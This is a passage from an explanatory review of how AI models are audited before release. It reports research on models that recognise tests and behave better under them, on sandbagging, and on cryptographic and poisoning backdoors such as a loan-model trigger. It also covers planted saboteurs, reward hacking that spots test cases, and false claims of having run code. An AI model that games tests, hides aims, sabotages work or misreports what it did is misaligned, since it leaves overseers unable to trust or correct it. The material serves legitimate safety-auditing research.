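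In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private conversations, but still informative. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use.

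WildChat works much less well for agents. On the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as on the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An outside auditor can therefore use WildChat to compare two chatbots, but would need a different collection to compare A and B.

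### Forecasting from the most provocative inputs

A sample without misbehaviour doesn't show how close the model came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each input by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model misbehaves when given that input once. An input that has never produced a harmful response may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

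Most of the risk often comes from a few inputs with unusually high probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these increase with the number of inputs in a regular way. If p is the elicitation probability that only one in n inputs exceeds, then approximately

−log p = C × n^(−d)

where C and d are constants. The researchers estimate both from the ten most provocative inputs in the test and then extrapolate to larger n.

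Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many inputs has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. Another factor of ten should shrink it by a third again, to about −2.67, which gives a probability of 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 inputs. For the worst of 100,000, the forecast is 1 in 60. An evaluator could thus predict a serious problem from 1,000 inputs that had produced no harmful responses.

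Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 inputs, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs. Their method also worked on multiple-choice questions that tested whether various system prompts (standing instructions from developers) would lead a model to seek power or resist being shut down.

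An evaluator can estimate the tiny probability of one particular sentence with little compute, by calculating it from the model's token probabilities. But sabotage by a coding agent can take many forms, so the evaluator would have to run the agent repeatedly on each task to estimate its probability. The forecast is also based on only ten inputs and assumes that future inputs will come from the same source.

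The method would fail if the trigger were narrow. If B plants a security hole whenever it works for one customer and never otherwise, the elicitation probability is 1 for that customer and 0 for everyone else. The ten most provocative tasks from other customers would provide no evidence of the behaviour.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

An evaluator with access to an earlier version of the model can also use Goodfire's amplification method, which exaggerates the changes a round of training made to the next-token probabilities. Goodfire also tested whether the method could reveal a change before the training had finished.

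In one experiment, OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, received a prompt asking it to say something harmful about a birthday party. Before further training, it refused in all 50,000 attempts. After 5% of that training, it again refused in all 50,000, which puts its compliance rate below about 1 in 17,000. But amplifying the difference between these two versions made the model comply in 1 of 25 attempts. By the end of the training, it complied in 1 of 100 attempts without amplification.

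The amplified model gave an early and correct warning, though the harmful responses were mostly unkind remarks such as "Your birthday is meaningless". The experiment covers only one prompt, which is too few to show how often amplification would warn of behaviour that never develops. An evaluator can use the method to decide what behaviour to look for, then measure how often it occurs by ordinary sampling.

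### How often models recognise tests

Larger samples are less useful if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. A system with its own aims might do this in order to be released, but a system might also do it merely because it has learned what graders reward.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own responses and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated conversations, and 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each kind of traditional test. Its written reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

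Models can also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. In the traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight or grading more generally in 62% to 76% of these tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

Other models can also tell tests from real conversations, to varying degrees. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both and measured how often each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best in its family.

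These figures depend on how researchers ask. Li and colleagues found that the questions that worked best for one model could be almost useless for another. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations in all six models studied distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

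### How recognition affects behaviour

Recognising a test matters for an audit only if it changes what the system does. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

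Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed grader, where nothing suggested that its honesty was being tested. Its low cheating rate on the tempting tasks may therefore reflect its ability to recognise such tasks more than its honesty elsewhere.

Anthropic's own audits also found signs that a model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity and found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

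A model may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

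Hsu and Arnesen think the reason may be that models often misjudge what a test is for, since the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them in the opposite direction. Two models with equal scores on a safety test may therefore behave differently in use just because they guessed its purpose differently.

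Suppose a system misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use. Then only the tests it fails to recognise count as evidence for the 3/n bound. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 tests, the evaluator effectively has only 100 clean runs, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. If it identifies only 5.1% of them as tests, as GPT-5.2 did with simulated conversations, 9,490 runs count and the bound hardly changes. These figures are a worst case, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

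### What realistic inputs can and cannot solve

The result for simulated conversations is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues obtained it by having GPT-5.2 continue its own past conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might notice the difference in style. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a conversation affects how much the conversation seems like a test to other models. The effect remained after they regenerated the last nine messages.

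Models can also recognise a test from the task itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which a language model simulated the user and the computer. They used it to repeat ordinary tasks that AISI staff had given the real tool. Shown a real run and an imitation, most models identified the test less often than they would have by guessing, and the best model was right 62% of the time.

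Souly and colleagues then used the same imitation for tasks in which a model could sabotage safety research. The models could tell these runs from real ones much more easily, although the software was the same. They found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they note that a model might attempt it only when very confident of not being caught.

They also point out that suspicion caused by the task may do less harm to a test than suspicion caused by fake surroundings. If a model is suspicious whenever it has an opportunity for sabotage, it will be suspicious of real opportunities too, so the test may still predict its behaviour. This holds only if the model can't confirm that an opportunity is real.

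*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a system that assumes it is being tested unless it has positive evidence otherwise. More realistic tests would not expose such a system, because it already behaves well whenever it is unsure. It might wait for something testers can't easily imitate, such as news of an event that happened after its release. Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, so that the system never becomes certain. This might prevent some misconduct, but it would not help an evaluator find a hidden aim before release.

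### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious developer could also choose a trigger that testers have practically no chance of finding. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, using a *digital signature*, a string of bits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a check to the finished model. If small details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, contain a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it did before. The company can then sell applicants the small changes that guarantee a loan.

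The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and altered models differ. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, the bank would need about 10³⁹ clean runs under the 3/n formula. Seeing some successful applications would not help either, because old signatures cannot be used to produce new ones.

The proof has three main assumptions:

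- the trainer is malicious and can alter the model;
- the tester can submit inputs and see outputs but can't examine the model itself;
- the tester has limited computing power, and the signature scheme is secure against it.

For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a tester can't efficiently detect the backdoor even after examining all the parameters and the training data. This stronger result requires further assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, and they did not prove it for large language models.

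Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a signature check, so the theorem is most relevant to people who use a model from a supplier they don't trust. But a finite set of tests can also miss a much simpler trigger, such as the name of one customer.

Later work found some defences. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea is to calculate the answer to one question from the model's answers to other, random questions. If the correct answers follow a linear function f, for example, then

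f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. A user can pick r at random and submit x + r and r, each of which looks random by itself, so the model never receives a trigger hidden in x. This depends on the correct answers having a suitable structure, which tasks such as repairing software don't obviously have.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Any procedure that teaches a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples is also a way to learn the trigger. A defender who has the model's parameters and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the procedure and reconstruct the trigger rule. In experiments with four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both failed when it was cryptographically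 hard to learn.

This finding does not contradict the 2022 result, which involves attackers who control the parameters or the randomness used in training. The finding also concerns reconstructing a trigger, which is a different task from detecting one. Before a release, an evaluator would usually have no examples of triggered inputs to learn from.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

All these tests concern the system the evaluator had at the time. The product people later use also includes system prompts, filters and rules for routing requests between models. The provider may change any of these without notice, which can produce a different policy under the same name.

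*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviews the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. To tell whether a published safety evaluation applies to the system in use, an outsider would need to know exactly which version the evaluators tested, which version the provider is serving now, and which kinds of changes lead the provider to repeat the evaluation. None of the 13 providers publishes all three.

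The paper also reports four small tests of systems in use. Behaviour varied between services offering the same model (DeepSeek V3), between languages within a single service, and over 30 days of repeated questions. Without better records from the provider, an outsider can't tell whether such a difference comes from a new model, a new filter or a different way of running the old model.

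## Trials on models with planted misbehaviour

When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, the auditors can't tell whether there was nothing to find or whether they missed it. Researchers therefore test their methods on models with *planted behaviours*, habits or hidden aims that they have deliberately trained into them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach. When misalignment arises naturally, the truth about it is often unknown, and other variables are hard to control.

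The strictest version is a *blind auditing contest*:

1. A red team trains the models, records what it planted, and checks that the behaviour is really there.
2. A blue team, which doesn't know how the models were trained, investigates them with an agreed set of tools and a time limit.
3. The blue team submits its conclusions, and the organisers compare them with the red team's record.

Some contests also include harmless models. Without them, a blue team that called every model dangerous would get a perfect result.

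### A hidden aim and four teams

Anthropic organised the best-known contest, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the models that grade answers during training, even where their grading is mistaken. This led to odd behaviour, such as recommending bottled water too often. They also trained the model to conceal this aim. Three of the four blue teams discovered it, and one helpful technique was checking which sparse autoencoder features were active.

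A person who knows the answer can't play again, so a contest with four teams gives little evidence about which tools made the difference. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gets around this by having an auditor agent play the same game many times. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and it often fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent.

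Two tools were key to the agent's wins, one for interpreting the model's internal workings and one for searching its training data by meaning. The second is a large advantage that outside auditors rarely have. It may also help less when nobody planted the model's aim. In this contest, the training data included planted documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, which a search could find, but a flawed reward can teach a model to cheat even if no training document mentions cheating.

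### AuditBench

Results from a single hidden aim are a narrow basis for choosing between tools. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 AuditBench models, introduced in the section on internal features, allow a broader comparison. They cover 14 behaviours, each trained into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions differ in whether the model learned the behaviour from documents or conversations and in how strongly it was trained not to confess. The milder method gave the model good denials to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

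The auditor agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in most of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. The table shows some of the results.

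| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from supplied first words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditor agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

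The helper model writes many varied inputs for the tool and returns all the results at once. Without the helper, the three best tools did no better than chat.

The averages also combine results that differed greatly between two kinds of model. On models that had learned from documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. On the models that had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

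Tools that read or change the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training. The five such tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse, whether the models had learned from documents or conversations.

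One success is relevant to agent B, the invented coding agent that plants a security hole for a single customer. Some AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely noticed this through chat, and no internal tool helped. But when it made the models write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model supplying the prompts, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditing agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Having a model write the user's side can therefore sometimes reveal a trigger that no tester would have guessed, although both of these models had only the milder training against confession.

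Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often the agent finds one, but not how often the same agent would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help the agent

A tool can produce strong evidence without making the agent using it more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three causes.

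The simplest explanation is that agents don't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. The helper version worked so much better partly because it didn't depend on the agent's initiative.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have.

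The third cause is the hardest to fix. It is fairly easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis, but much harder to think of the hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Sparse autoencoders showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but the agents attributed it to flattery.

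Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and more capable agents may do better. But the diffing agents that missed the assumption about gender also stopped too early, so a release audit should record what its tools found as well as what the agent concluded.

### Saboteurs with ordinary average scores

People can fill some of this gap. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to classify the five models and got all of them right, which had a 1 in 32 chance of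 happening by coin toss.

The automated report alone identified only one saboteur. The other two had average misbehaviour scores similar to those of the harmless models, even though the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. The system lost this information when it averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour.

Rare sabotage can have little effect on an average score. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while typical transcripts score 2, the sabotage raises the average by only 20 × 8 / 2,100, or less than 0.08. The researcher found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which takes little time and doesn't depend on the average.

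These models made no attempt to hide their sabotage. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice it. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to find, because no single transcript would prove sabotage.

### Models that deliberately underperform

The trials so far concern models that misbehave while scoring well. A model can also score badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A capable model that sandbags can match a weak model's best score. If the test measures a dangerous ability such as hacking, the developers may then release the capable model with too few safeguards.

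Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute on detecting deliberate underperformance. Of the five models the red team supplied, Cedar underperformed on many tasks, Oak only on hacking challenges, and the other three were harmless. The red team could switch the underperformance off, which showed that Cedar and Oak had the abilities they appeared to lack.

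The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability it gave that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
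|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model after the first phase and two after the second. Calling all five harmless would have been right about three. After the first phase, the team even wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. (The estimates are probably more extreme than the team's real beliefs, because of the thresholds for winning.)

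**Reading transcripts** failed. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but found many things suspicious in those of harmless models. An LLM used to read transcripts flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test as possibly deliberate because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, padded to look larger. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for deception.

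Changing the prompt worked no better. The team hoped that sandbagging models would improve more than harmless ones, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar, a sandbagging model. Asking models to incriminate themselves also failed.

**Probes**, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception, did better. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on Cedar's scores. The probes failed on Oak.

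Training on one correct example of the tested task was the most effective method. It restored Cedar's full performance wherever the team tried it. The team ran out of time with Oak, and Taylor and colleagues learned only afterwards that the method would have raised its score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. Training on a different task exposed Cedar, which held back on almost every task, but did not expose Oak. Training the models to stop refusing requests had no useful effect on either.

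Even the best method produced false alarms. One example raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points, although Baobab had not been holding back. On tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can repeat the winning moves from the example.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can prove it is there. This makes sense for measuring an ability, where it doesn't matter why the score went up. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. The method also requires correct examples, which are hard to produce for open-ended work, and permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack.

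### Background material for the auditor

An auditor agent's result also depends on what it reads before it starts. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Petri on ordinary models with no planted misbehaviour. The auditor had to invent coding situations that would tempt the target model into reward hacking. In one condition it received no extra material. In another it could look through a real software project for inspiration, and in a third it could read transcripts of the target's attempts at impossible coding tasks, with a short description of the benchmark they came from.

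Three other models judged each run on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores over about 20 runs each.

| Auditor | Target | No material | Software project | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

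When GPT-5.6 Sol audits the two target models without any material, both score 1.7. When Grok 4.5 audits them with the transcripts, they score 7.0 and 9.1, a gap too large to be chance. A tie in an automated audit may therefore mean only that the auditor failed to provoke misbehaviour in either model.

Most of the increase remained when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, so the transcripts were not the main cause. The auditor had probably learned more about how to set a trap. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking. The reduction from real software projects was more robust, and recurred with that description in three of the four pairs.

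It isn't clear which score is most accurate. If a real project leaves the auditor less freedom to construct a temptation, the low score underestimates the problem. If the target behaves better because the work looks real, the low score is a better guide to normal use. For harmful compliance and flattery, neither kind of material had a consistent effect. Anyone comparing two models should at least use the same auditor and material for both, and repeat the comparison with another auditor.

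### Which kinds of difference the trials represent

Most planted behaviours are *untested-input differences*, so the auditor has to find an input that ordinary tests lack. The saboteurs behaved badly mainly on Anthropic's own work, and many AuditBench models misbehave only on a particular subject or with a particular kind of user.

*Recorded shortcuts* are less common in these trials. Examples include the AuditBench models that write code to recognise test cases and the reward hacking in Slater and colleagues' experiment. The habits that misled the blue team in the sandbagging contest, such as double negatives, are *harmless differences*. More trials should include such differences, because auditors will find many of them in a real release audit.

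These trials only imitate *test-dependent behaviour*. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to perform badly on tests; the models did not work out that they were being tested and decide to hold back. Taylor and colleagues note that a model which has to reason about when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the auditor's methods and be harder to catch. None of these trials measures how well an audit works against a model that recognises the audit and changes its behaviour in response.

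### How realistic planted behaviours are

The main objection to these trials is that planted behaviours are narrower and more artificial than misalignment from ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that make it easy to identify (see the section on internal features), so a method might do well by detecting those traces rather than the misbehaviour itself.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily it can be found. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Tools for reading the models' internals still did far better on some versions than on others.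 The habit was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. It was usually harder still to find when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

This supports the objection, but artificial training doesn't always make detection easier. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities. One set of models, trained to answer yes or no about buying a car, scored 86% as well as the original model in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of the models with harmless habits, a common tool for turning activations into words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a success rate on planted models could be higher or lower than the rate on models whose misbehaviour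 wasn't planted.

Planted models also differ in how clearly they show their stated behaviour. If a model hardly shows it, an auditor may miss it because there was little to find. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, therefore filtered the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, by how clearly each one showed its behaviour compared with the original model, and tested seven.

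The usual defence of planting misbehaviour is that no other ground truth exists, and natural test cases are indeed rare. One comes from Chinese developers, who train their models to censor certain political subjects. The facts being withheld are well known. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses 90 questions on such subjects. Asking the censored model to classify its own responses was one of the best ways to detect false answers. That is encouraging, though a model that censors one subject has not necessarily learned to protect a secret aim.

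Kane and colleagues also used natural cases. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but changes only a small share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need fewer changes to show it everywhere. They measure this with the ratio

R = (behaviour after training a share p of the parameters) / (behaviour after training all of them)

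The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, but other researchers needed a huge search to find prompts that bring this out. With p = 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found. Safety training may have made those two behaviours unusually hard to teach. But in Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, training 5% of the parameters was enough to bring this out, while neutral habits such as answering in Greek needed at least 25%.

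The method can compare two models that behave identically in ordinary tests. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must suspect the right behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Natural cases are biased too. They are known only because somebody has found them, so they probably include too many flaws that existing methods can find. With planted behaviours, researchers can also count the ones that everybody missed. The best available evidence for a method is therefore success on both natural and planted cases, with behaviours planted in several ways and harmless models mixed in. A failure is often easier to interpret than a success. If auditors can't find a narrow behaviour that they know someone may have planted, there is little reason to rely on the same methods to find a subtler one that nobody intended.
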